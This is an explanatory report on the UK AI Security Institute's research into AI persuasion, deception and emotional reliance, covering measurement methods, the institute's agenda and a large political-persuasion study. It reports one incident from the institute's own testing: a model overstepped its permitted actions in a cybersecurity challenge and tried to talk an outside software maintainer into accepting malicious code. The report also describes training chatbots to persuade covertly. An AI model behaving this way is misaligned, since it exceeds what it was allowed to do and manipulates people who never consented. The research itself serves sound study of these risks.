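# Persuasion, emotional reliance and societal impact in the research of the UK AI Security Institute

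## The institute and the kinds of influence it studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that studies the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific basis for judging how dangerous advanced AI is. It is best known for testing whether models can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon. It also runs large experiments on whether people who talk to these models change their opinions, give away secrets or grow attached to the models.

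AISI works mainly for the British state. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, in a reorganisation that broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it had been based. Its directors also write to the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* also names the US government, national security partners, a network of similar institutes abroad and AI companies as recipients of its findings. AISI tests the companies' models, tells them what it found and suggests fixes. This work depends on the companies' consent because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs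 a Second Act*, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, models' ability to act alone or escape human control, and the strength of companies' built-in safeguards. The programme also studies "societal impacts", AISI's term for AI's effects on people and institutions, as distinct from help with weapons or cyberattacks.

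A recent hacking test contrasts with that last strand. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for a model to attack. AISI built this range, Zero Energy, to be its hardest so far, with stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A dozen runs are enough to be fairly sure, because the network starts out the same each time and the model either breaks through or doesn't. The test involves no people, but researchers need human participants to find out whether a chatbot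 can talk someone into a belief.

### What counts as influence

Anna Gausen, who works on human influence at AISI, set out the institute's vocabulary in a talk published in December 2025, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. Gausen (2025) defines human influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have.

The word "otherwise" matters most in this definition because it makes influence a difference between what happened and what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, and many of the methods described below exist to get around that problem. The definition also covers both harmful and beneficial influence. A chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting and one that talks a pensioner out of their savings have both influenced someone, so a finding that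 a model is influential does not by itself show that it is dangerous.

Gausen divides influence into three capabilities. Persuasion is the capability to directly convince users to adopt a belief or take an action. Deception is the capability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically. A model that gives the wrong date for an election because its training data were wrong misleads a voter without deceiving them in this sense. It is hard to say what "deliberately" means for a language model, but experimenters can partly avoid the question by ordering the deception themselves. In a guessing game that the AI Security Institute describes in its agenda, one player questions another who has instructions either to be honest or to lie, so the experimenters know whether that player was told to deceive.

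The remaining capability, relationship-seeking, means producing outputs that encourage users to treat the model as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. This is a behavior of the model, and it differs from emotional reliance, in which a user turns to AI for comfort or company in a way that is hard to give up. Relationship-seeking may lead to emotional reliance, but that has to be shown.

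In practice the capabilities mix. Gausen's examples are a system that lies to a user to persuade them, and a system that uses its rapport with the user, or what it has learned about them, to persuade them more effectively.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, instead of by giving them reasons they can inspect. The term comes up constantly in this field, though it is not one of Gausen's three. A friend who wants you to take the bus to work, and shows you that a season ticket costs half of what you spend on parking, is persuading you. You can check the prices, and you can reply that the bus doesn't run late enough. A letting agent who tells a tired couple that another family will sign for the flat tonight, when there is no other family, is manipulating them. The agent's tactic stops working as soon as the couple learn how it was done, while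 the friend's argument is just as strong after it is explained.

AISI's documents do not always make this distinction. Its agenda groups "overt persuasion, deception and manipulation" together as deliberate attempts to influence people so as to reduce their autonomy of thought or action. That description fits the letting agent much better than the friend. The agenda also includes a category that Gausen's talk leaves out, imperceptible influence, meaning subtle and unconscious steering of users for commercial or political ends.

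The looseness matters because measuring how far a conversation moves someone's opinion doesn't reveal how the model moved it. A ten-point shift on a scale looks the same whether the model used accurate facts or invented ones. To find out which it used, researchers have to check the claims in the transcripts as a separate piece of work.

### Five ways of measuring it

Gausen lists five broad methods, roughly in order of how complex and expensive they are.

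The method that needs the fewest resources is the refusal benchmark, which counts how often a model complies with a fixed set of requests it should refuse. To build one, AISI's criminal misuse team worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. The team reworded and repeated the requests to make a large dataset, then ran it across a variety of models. A language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A benchmark for influence would work the same way, with requests to draft a romance scam, say, or to pose as a human being. It can show which requests a model refuses, and researchers can rerun it on every new release. AISI acknowledges that its crime benchmark covers only text, looks at a single exchange and measures only compliance. An influence benchmark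 with the same limits would not show whether a scam the model agreed to write would fool anyone.

Researchers also use automated conversations in which a second AI system plays the user over many turns, and they watch for the point at which influencing behaviour appears. This can reveal behaviour that a single exchange would miss, such as a model staying neutral for ten messages and then starting to flatter the user or press its case on the eleventh. The simulated user can report that it has changed its mind, but it has no vote, savings or loneliness for the model to affect. Researchers would have to compare its reactions with those of real people to learn how similar they are.

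In red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave. The method is good at finding the worst that a determined person can get out of a system, and the effort required is also informative. When the AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart, its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past the first and more than 7 hours to get past the second. An influence red-teamer might try to get a companion chatbot to make a user feel guilty for logging off. Success would show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often ordinary users encounter it or how it affects them, since the expert knows exactly what is going on.

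Monitoring usage data means analysing logs of real conversations after a company has released its model. The logs capture people using the model for their own reasons, with outcomes that no experimenter arranged. But they make it hard to separate cause from effect. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out, and the logs look much the same either way. The logs also don't record what happens after the user closes the window. And they usually belong to the companies, so researchers again depend on the companies' goodwill.

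The last and most expensive method is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance. Researchers can then attribute a difference in outcome to the condition, which they cannot do with usage data. Real participants talk to AI systems that differ in some way the researchers control, and the researchers measure what the participants then think, feel or do. Trials are artificial, because participants know they are in a study, and slow, so the model they talked to may be out of date by the time anyone publishes.

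### Why AISI prefers trials with people

Gausen thinks the first two methods, both automated, are the most common, and she values them as signals that researchers can collect regularly. She objects that they cover only the model's side of the conversation, and lists three things that researchers cannot determine from the model's text.

Influence depends first on the user, because people differ in how susceptible they are and in what they already believe. An argument for nationalising the railways won't change the view of someone who already agrees with it, but it may have a large effect on someone who has never thought about the subject. The length of exposure also matters, because influence can build up over repeated conversations, and a test of one exchange would miss a habit that takes weeks to form. So does the setting, since a warm message from a bank's help desk reads differently from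 the same message in an app that someone opens every night before sleeping.

A grader can read a model's answer and say that it contains a persuasive argument, but finding out whether it persuaded anyone requires studying its effect on readers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) made a similar point about deception, arguing that the key thing to measure is whether a system's outputs actually deceive the people who use it. Gausen calls randomised trials the "gold standard" for measuring effects on human behaviour and psychology, and by her count AISI's trials had involved nearly 100,000 participants by the end of 2025.

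That seems right, but it is an argument for using trials as the final measurement, not for abandoning other methods. Nobody can run a month-long trial on every new model, and a benchmark that flags a sudden change in behaviour can at least help identify which models to put through one.

### Control groups and percentage points

An invented example shows how to read the results. Suppose 1,000 people join a study about closing a town's high street to cars. A computer sorts them at random into two groups of 500. One group spends ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the closure. The other, the control group, talks to the same chatbot about cooking. Everyone then rates their support for the closure from 0 to 100. The first group averages 58 and the control group 50, so the effect is 8 percentage points.

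The people who talked about cooking let the researchers estimate how much opinion would have changed without the argument. Suppose the researchers had also asked everyone beforehand, and both groups had started at 47. Looking only at the group that heard the argument, they would have credited its whole 11-point rise to the chatbot. But 3 of those points would have come anyway, since the control group rose by 3 with no argument at all. Perhaps the local paper ran a story that week, or perhaps people warm to an idea when someone asks them about it twice. The control group is the nearest thing available to the "otherwise" in Gausen's definition because people were sorted into groups at random. If they had chosen their own conversation, those who already disliked cars might have chosen the one about traffic.

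An effect of 8 points is an average shift, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 80 while the rest stayed put. These two cases could have very different effects on an election or a referendum.

The measured difference also varies by chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for opinions, then with 500 people in each group the margin of error on the difference is a little under 4 points, so an effect of 8 points is clearly distinguishable from zero. With 50 in each group the margin is about 12 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance. Comparing chatbots with each other is harder. To have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a chatbot with a true effect of 8 points from one with a true effect of 10, by the usual statistical standard, researchers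 would need roughly 3,500 people per chatbot, or fewer if they adjust for what each person thought beforehand. This is why a persuasion study that compares many models can have 77,000 participants, as AISI's largest did. AISI reports its persuasion results as average differences in percentage points from a control group, each with a 95% confidence interval.

A trial's control group determines what the trial measures. AISI uses the same logic in biology, where it compared non-experts who had a frontier model with non-experts who had only the internet, and asked both groups to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if, hypothetically, 20 in 100 of the internet group had succeeded, the result would correspond to about 54 in 100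 of the group with the model. Because the control group could search the web, the result measures what AI adds to a search engine. In the high street example, the control group heard no argument, so the 8-point difference doesn't show whether the chatbot was more persuasive than a decent leaflet would have been.

Gausen argues that the subject is urgent because of reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy belief linked to AI. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to any of these, so the trials measure milder effects that might lead to them, such as a shift on an opinion scale or a feeling of attachment after a month of conversations. Showing that these effects lead to serious harm requires separate evidence, which a larger sample would not provide. Gausen describes the present understanding of those causal links as "still quite immature".

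## How research on people and society entered the institute's agenda

The British government listed persuasion and companionship among the risks of AI before it had an institute to study them. Its October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, groups AI risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and influence on people comes up under all three.

Under societal harms, the government worried about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, because it could promote skewed or radical views. Under misuse, it described disinformation that an AI system writes for one reader, and systems that learn from millions of conversations how to influence people better. Under loss of control, it argued that because AI systems exist almost entirely on computers, a system acting against its operators would have to work mostly by exploiting software or manipulating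 people.

The government therefore gathered early signs that models could manipulate people. One user of a companion chatbot built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side, and they were considerably more likely to agree with that side in a later survey.

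Bias had its own section in the societal harms chapter. The government added that a model that discriminates can count as an alignment failure, since its developers never intended the discrimination. But the paper's chapters on misuse and loss of control do not cover bias, and this mattered later, when ministers narrowed the institute's remit.

### The founding list

The institute opened on 2 November 2023 as the permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that it would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", as The Independent recalled in 2025.

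The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned this promise into a plan in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The plan named four areas for early testing: dual-use capabilities (skills that also help attackers), societal impacts, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.

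DSIT included all this because it judged that current systems already caused such harms, and that the harms would probably increase as AI spread through society. It also expected to do part of the work after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used the model. That makes sense for this area in particular, because a loss of trust in institutions would only show up once many people had used the model for some time, whereas a tester can find out before release whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent.

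Persuasion also appeared under dual-use capabilities, next to cybercrime and weapons acquisition. DSIT put the ability to deceive human operators under loss of control. Of the four testing areas, only societal impacts included bias.

### From bias to influence

In February 2024 the institute appointed Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as the research director in charge of its societal impacts work. Hogarth (2024) announced the appointment in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as the institute's chair.

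AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) came out four days later and made the agenda more specific. AISI now defined societal impacts as the direct effects of advanced AI on individuals and society, including how interacting with a system affects people and which tasks they use it for, in private and at work. Its misuse testing no longer included persuasion and was limited to chemistry, biology and hacking. But AISI now listed persuading or deceiving humans among the abilities to test for in autonomous systems, along with copying themselves online.

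AISI said it had started with risks that were "both significant and plausible" and that its staff or partners could work on. The institute had about two dozen researchers at the time, so a topic may have been missing only because nobody there could study it yet.

The same document includes the institute's own research on bias, drawn from the demonstrations it had prepared for the November summit. Its researchers repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes persisted. They also designed a new test of career advice, in which a language model recommended careers for invented teenagers with various interests and personalities. The researchers changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs to see whether the advice changed. The model played the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and drew on what it had supposedly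 learned during the friendship.

In AISI's example, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. AISI chose careers because bias there would have a concrete cost to the user in lower earnings.

This study was about bias, but it closely resembled the later research on influence because it had an artificial friend advise a young person on a big decision. No real teenager read the advice, so the test couldn't show whether anyone would have followed it. AISI seems to have seen this problem, because it said it wanted to ground such tests in realistic user behaviour. It was preparing studies with human participants and would focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts" (effects on how people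 feel and on what they know and believe). AISI had therefore begun to move from bias to influence a year before any minister told it not to work on bias.

### Grants for studying society

Testing a model, even with human participants, doesn't show what happens when hospitals or banks start to depend on it. In May 2024, at a second international summit in Seoul, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced funding for research into how society can adapt to the changes AI brings, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* justifies this research on the grounds that the risks depend on both the model and the systems and infrastructure around it.

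AISI called this field systemic AI safety. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains it with an example from computer security. An ordinary capability test measures how much a model can help with a cyberattack, while systemic research measures how vulnerable the infrastructure under attack is and tries to make it less so, perhaps by using AI to defend it. AISI wanted to be ready for much wider use of AI within two to five years. It also argued, as ministers often did, that dealing with the risks would make the public more confident in AI and so help the economy grow.

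AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) states that the grant competition "will extend AISI's activities to include systemic safety", drawing on experts in universities, companies and civil society. The institute was entering this area mainly by funding outside researchers. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first phase had £4 million of the £8.5 million total.

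More than 300 applications came in. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI picked 20 projects to receive up to £200,000 each. If every project received the maximum, the grants would total the full £4 million.

Among the winners, a team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed to study how AI-made disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder. Researchers at Oxford, McGill and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, wanted to build AI agents that help people judge whether information is reliable. Other projects covered AI in court decisions, the skills of workers who operate automated ships, and wearable devices that can see and hear their surroundings. The two projects on misinformation are the closest to AISI's own experiments,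 but none of the 20 titles mentions persuasion or companionship. The grants funded research on institutions and infrastructure, while AISI itself studied how individuals interact with chatbots.

### The renaming of February 2025

Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute will concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

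Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, on crimes that AI might make easier. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which the team would look for ways to prevent.

Ministers gave several reasons for the change, mostly ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He said that other parts of his department dealt with bias, and pointed to its work on AI assurance, which is about adopting the technology safely, and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that the change matched "public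 expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no poll or consultation.

The institute's founding plan listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test, and one of its first public demonstrations was about a model giving poorer teenagers different career advice. That record is hard to reconcile with Kyle's statement in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", or with Hogarth's that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle's written statement was more careful. He said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects, which is fair, since bias had only ever been part of one area out of four. But the government was still dropping something that the institute had done. Critics noticed, among them Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. He told The Independent of his concern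 in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The government published no reason for keeping the research on influence. The press release, Kyle's statement and his letter don't mention persuasion, manipulation or attachment to chatbots, so any explanation is an inference.

The most likely explanation is that influence already had a place in the security argument. Kyle named fraud each time he described the new focus, and fraudsters work by persuading people. He also spoke in Munich of people who might use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which could easily include political persuasion. And since 2023 the government had treated manipulation as one way people might lose control of AI. Apart from the remark about alignment in the discussion paper, nobody in government had made a similar security argument for studying bias.

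A government body also has to make different judgements when it studies bias than when it studies influence. To call career advice biased, AISI needs a standard of fairness, and Kyle specifically ruled out "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". AISI can measure whether a chatbot changes people's minds about nationalising the railways without taking a view on the policy itself. Researchers do have to judge disputed political claims when they check whether a persuasive model told the truth. Still, a minister who wants to stay out of arguments over speech would find it easier to defend a measurement of influence than a verdict on bias.

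### The 2025 research agenda

The research agenda of May 2025 was the first full account of what the renamed institute would study. It lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The old societal impacts area is no longer a single domain. Roughly speaking, its questions about what AI does to the people who use it moved to human influence, and those about how AI spreads through the economy and public services moved to societal resilience.

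The AI Security Institute wrote that it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. How well chatbots' effects on their users meet these criteria is a separate question.

#### Human influence

In its problem statement for human influence, AISI reasoned that as people hand more decisions over to AI systems, those systems may become able to manipulate them openly or steer them without their noticing. It feared that individuals would lose autonomy, and that someone could manipulate large groups of people and cause social instability. The risk of social instability makes this look like a matter for a security institute. It is also the harder of the two to study, because an experiment on individuals can't show what happens to a society.

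AISI planned to work mainly through laboratory studies with human participants. The risks it named included deliberate persuasion, imperceptible steering and para-social relationships, which are one-sided emotional bonds like those people have long formed with television presenters. AISI worried that a user with such a bond to a chatbot would be easier to manipulate. It had also surveyed more than a thousand people in Britain about chatbots that behave like humans. Most agreed that an AI system should avoid expressing emotions and should disclose that it isn't human.

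The planned studies covered:

- how persuasive models are when they use images, sound or video as well as text
- whether models have theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, which a deceiver needs
- whether long contact with a relationship-seeking model changes people's preferences or behaviour
- whether advice from a model on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off

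In 2023 AISI had asked whether a model giving career advice treated rich and poor teenagers alike. When it returned to career advice, it asked instead whether people who took a model's advice were better off for it. Such a study could still miss unfairness, because the average user can benefit even if some groups get worse advice than others.

AISI also wanted the team's expertise to inform work on other threats, above all social engineering (tricking people into giving access, information or money) in cyberattacks. The guessing game in the agenda is an example of this overlap. One player asks questions to work out the other's gender, and an AI system can take either role. AISI described the skills the game measures, such as reading intentions and manipulating people towards a goal, as a "critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". The October 2023 discussion paper had made the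 same argument, but without an experiment.

The criminal misuse team's work also overlapped with the study of human influence, since the team planned to test whether models that produce sound, images and video could help with impersonation in scams.

#### Societal resilience

AISI called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025". In its problem statement, AISI expected the spread of advanced AI to significantly disrupt institutions and the social fabric, but said it was unclear how critical sectors were using AI, how fast they would adopt more of it, and how well British society would cope. The team planned to concentrate on sectors with large effects on people's lives, especially where people encounter AI they cannot control or consent to.

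A patient whose hospital uses AI to decide who gets seen first is a simple example. The patient may never exchange a word with the system, so an experiment on conversations would reveal nothing about the risk. AISI therefore planned to gather data on how organisations and individuals use AI, and to add interviews, case studies and observation in the field. It meant to model how several large risks were developing:

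- people relying too much on AI
- instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact
- danger to health or security from unreliable answers
- economic damage from changes in the job market
- risks to critical infrastructure with AI built into it
- the effects of AI-generated content on a mass scale

The team's work was new, but its subject was less so. AISI had said in February 2024 that it would study which tasks people use AI for, and the grants had already paid outsiders to look at finance, healthcare and interacting agents. In 2025 it brought the subject in-house. The plans were vaguer than those for human influence; they listed risks to track but no particular experiment.

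### What the Trends Report included

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 was AISI's first publication for a general audience to present results on societal impacts alongside those on hacking and biology. From the many effects on its list, AISI chose to cover political persuasion and information-seeking, emotional dependence, and critical infrastructure. It explained that combining technical testing with analysis of real-world risks lets it identify impacts "closely coupled with capability progress", as opposed to "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

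The rule is meant to limit the report to effects that should grow as models improve. The institute can add something here because it already measures models' capabilities and can compare them with the effects. It can't do the same for unemployment, which also depends on interest rates, employers and many other things. Economic damage from changes in the labour market was on the societal resilience team's list in May, but by December the rule excluded it.

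The three chosen topics don't fit the rule equally well. Persuasion fits very closely, because AISI could plot the effect on people's opinions against the computing power used to train each model. On emotional dependence, AISI reported how many people use AI for comfort or company, and how users of one companion service reacted when the service went down. This is evidence that the attachment exists, but it doesn't show that more capable models produce more of it. The popularity of companion apps could explain the attachment just as well.

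The report's third case was critical infrastructure, where AISI studied finance. It wanted to know how much freedom AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, have to act in the financial system, so it looked at Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, interfaces that connect a model to outside tools. For example, one server might let a model look up a share price, while another might let it buy the share with the user's money.

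The researchers identified more than 1,000 financial servers among 27,899 listings in three public sources. A language model sorted these into five levels of autonomy based on each server's tools and description, and people checked the results. At the lower levels an agent could mainly read and analyse data, while at the two highest it could carry out actions such as trades or cryptocurrency transfers. AISI then looked at the servers published each month from December 2024 to July 2025. Those at the two highest levels increasingly dominated new releases, and their share rose most sharply between June and July.

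AISI's data are best read as an early warning that tools for handing money to agents were becoming common. They don't establish AISI's stronger conclusion, that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. AISI called them usage data, but the researchers classified public listings, which show that someone has built a tool, not that anyone trusts it with money. A server that nobody ever installed counts as much as one that moves millions. AISI noted that it hadn't checked the publishers' claims about what their servers could do, and it couldn't see the private systems that banks build for themselves, where most of the money presumably is. The data also cover only eight months, which is a short time for identifying a trend, particularly when the biggest jump comes in the last month.

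This case stems from the societal resilience agenda, which had listed both interacting agents in markets and AI in critical infrastructure. It has little to do with influence in Gausen's sense, since an agent can lose a customer's savings without changing anyone's beliefs or feelings.

### The programme in late 2026

AISI promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but in October 2026 its home page still linked to the first, which covers models released up to October 2025. The page also featured AISI's persuasion study, published in *Science*, next to a comparison of how well open-weight and closed models can hack. The institute evidently still wanted visitors to see its research on influence.

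Besides moving to the Cabinet Office, AISI got a new vice-chair in September 2026, Jade Leung, who had joined from OpenAI in the institute's early days. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also serve as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November that AISI's way of working was under threat because it centres on seeing the most advanced models before their release. The research on influence is probably less exposed to this threat than AISI's other work. AISI trained open-source models itself for the persuasion experiments, and it can always recruit people to talk to a chatbot already on the market. Without early access, it would lose the chance to warn a company before release, but it could still measure a model's effect on people.

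The Human Influence team was still at work when AISI published *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* on 7 December 2026. It covers two years of AISI's research, with dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. A year earlier, Gausen had put the number of participants in AISI's trials at nearly 100,000, so the two figures probably cover different sets of studies. The team described its question as "what can AI get people to do?", in contrast to the usual question of what AI can do.

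The examples at the start of that review are all about security. State-linked groups had used AI to invent identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, extremists had used it to recruit, and others had used it to produce propaganda quickly in many languages. AISI also described an incident from its own testing in the summer of 2026. A model given a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was permitted to do and, among other things, tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source software project, who was not part of the test, to accept malicious code. About a year before this attempt at social engineering, in May 2025, AISI had planned to use its knowledge of influence to prepare for such tactics in cyberattacks.

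## What makes a conversational model persuasive

AISI's largest experiment on influence tested which features of an AI system make it good at changing political opinions. If persuasiveness comes mainly from a model's size, the few companies that can afford to train the biggest models will hold most of the power to persuade. If it comes from cheaper training done afterwards, a small political group could have that power too. If it depends on personal details about each user, keeping those details away from chatbots would be an obvious defence.

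In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested all three possibilities, along with several rhetorical strategies. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 19 models argued for 707 political stances. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The team came from AISI and several universities, including Oxford and MIT. It released a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the final version that December.

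Accounts of the study differ on how many people took part. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives nearly 77,000. This total is the sum of 29,560 participants in the first experiment, 27,605 in the second and 19,812 in the third, so anyone who joined more than one is counted more than once. In the supplement to the *Science* version, the researchers report 42,357 different people, based on their accounts on Prolific, the website that recruited them.

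About three quarters of the responses in the second and third experiments therefore came from people who had already taken part in an earlier one. At the end of that earlier experiment, they had read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. There is little sign that this made them harder to persuade. One version of GPT-4o was used in all three experiments, and it shifted opinion by between 8.4 and 8.6 points each time.

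The participants were adults in Britain, but not a representative sample. When the researchers reweighted their analysis of model size to match the census by age, sex and education, the results hardly changed.

### One participant's session

Participants start the session by writing briefly about one thing they would change about the world, and GPT-4 screens out anyone whose answer is incoherent. They then give details such as their age, education and party, and a computer picks a political stance at random.

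Suppose the stance is that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant rates three statements from 0 to 100: how far they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the second rating and average the three. Say the average is 40. The participant then explains this view in a text box.

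Next the computer randomly picks a model and a persuasion strategy. The model has instructions to win the user over to the stance, or to strengthen their support if they already agree, without revealing that it is trying to persuade them. The consent form told participants only that they might talk to an AI model. They must complete two turns of conversation and can continue for up to ten, for the same fee. The average political conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so many people evidently found it interesting enough to continue.

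Afterwards the participant answers the same three questions, and this time the average might be 52. They see their old and new ratings side by side and write down why the ratings changed. They also rate how much they enjoyed the conversation, how much they learned, how strong the arguments were and whether they felt understood. A final page explains what the study was about.

People in the control group go through the same steps, but their chatbot talks about something like dogs, working from home or iPhones. (In the first experiment, some of them read a non-political text instead.)

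### From ratings to an effect

To estimate the chatbot's effect, the researchers fit an equation to everyone's ratings:

opinion after = a + b × opinion before + e × treatment

Treatment is 1 for people who had a political conversation and 0 for the control group, so e is the average effect in percentage points. Including the earlier opinion makes the estimate more precise, because it accounts for much of the variation in final ratings. In the first conversation of the first experiment, e was 8.4 points for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 8.9).

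Dropouts could distort the comparison, since the people who stay may be those who liked the chatbot. Overall, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, but 11% of those who talked to the smallest model dropped out, compared with 3% of the control group. The researchers therefore reran the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion, and found substantively the same results.

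### Larger models

The researchers measured a model's scale by the amount of computation used to train it. The largest model, Grok-3, took more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B.

Companies use different, undisclosed methods for post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, so comparing GPT-4o with Grok-3 doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The researchers therefore gave ten open-weight models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.8 points of persuasion (confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). The half-billion-parameter Qwen moved people by 1.2 points, barely distinguishable from zero, while Llama 3.1-405B, with about 800 times as many parameters, moved them by 8.7.

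Across all the models, persuasiveness rose by 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in compute. On this trend, a model with a hundred times the compute of the frontier models of early 2025 would score 3.2 points above their average of 10.6.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two directly, they estimated the gap at 3.5 points. The newer version also shifted opinion more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. The researchers conclude that post-training can easily matter more than scale.

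I would be misleading to treat this as a clean experiment, however.

That reading assumes that OpenAI changed only the post-training between the two versions, which outsiders can't check. The scale of company models is also guesswork. The researchers list two estimates of GPT-4o's training compute, and one is four times the other. Among company models alone, they found no reliable link between scale and persuasion (0.3 points per tenfold increase), but the interval, −1.2 to 1.9, includes the slope they found among the open models. There is strong evidence that post-training matters, but only weak evidence that scale has stopped mattering at the frontier.

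### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment the researchers trained models specifically to persuade, using conversations from the first. They tried two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. To find good examples, the researchers first discarded conversations with the weakest models. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from facts such as their starting opinion, the issue, their age and their politics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They used a prediction because someone who strongly agrees at the end may have already agreed at the start. The researchers trained the models on 9,270 of these conversations.

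For reward modelling, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, on 56,283 conversations, cut off at various points, to predict how persuasive each would turn out to be. During a live conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The researchers applied both methods to a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The table gives the effects in percentage points relative to the control group.

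| Training | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

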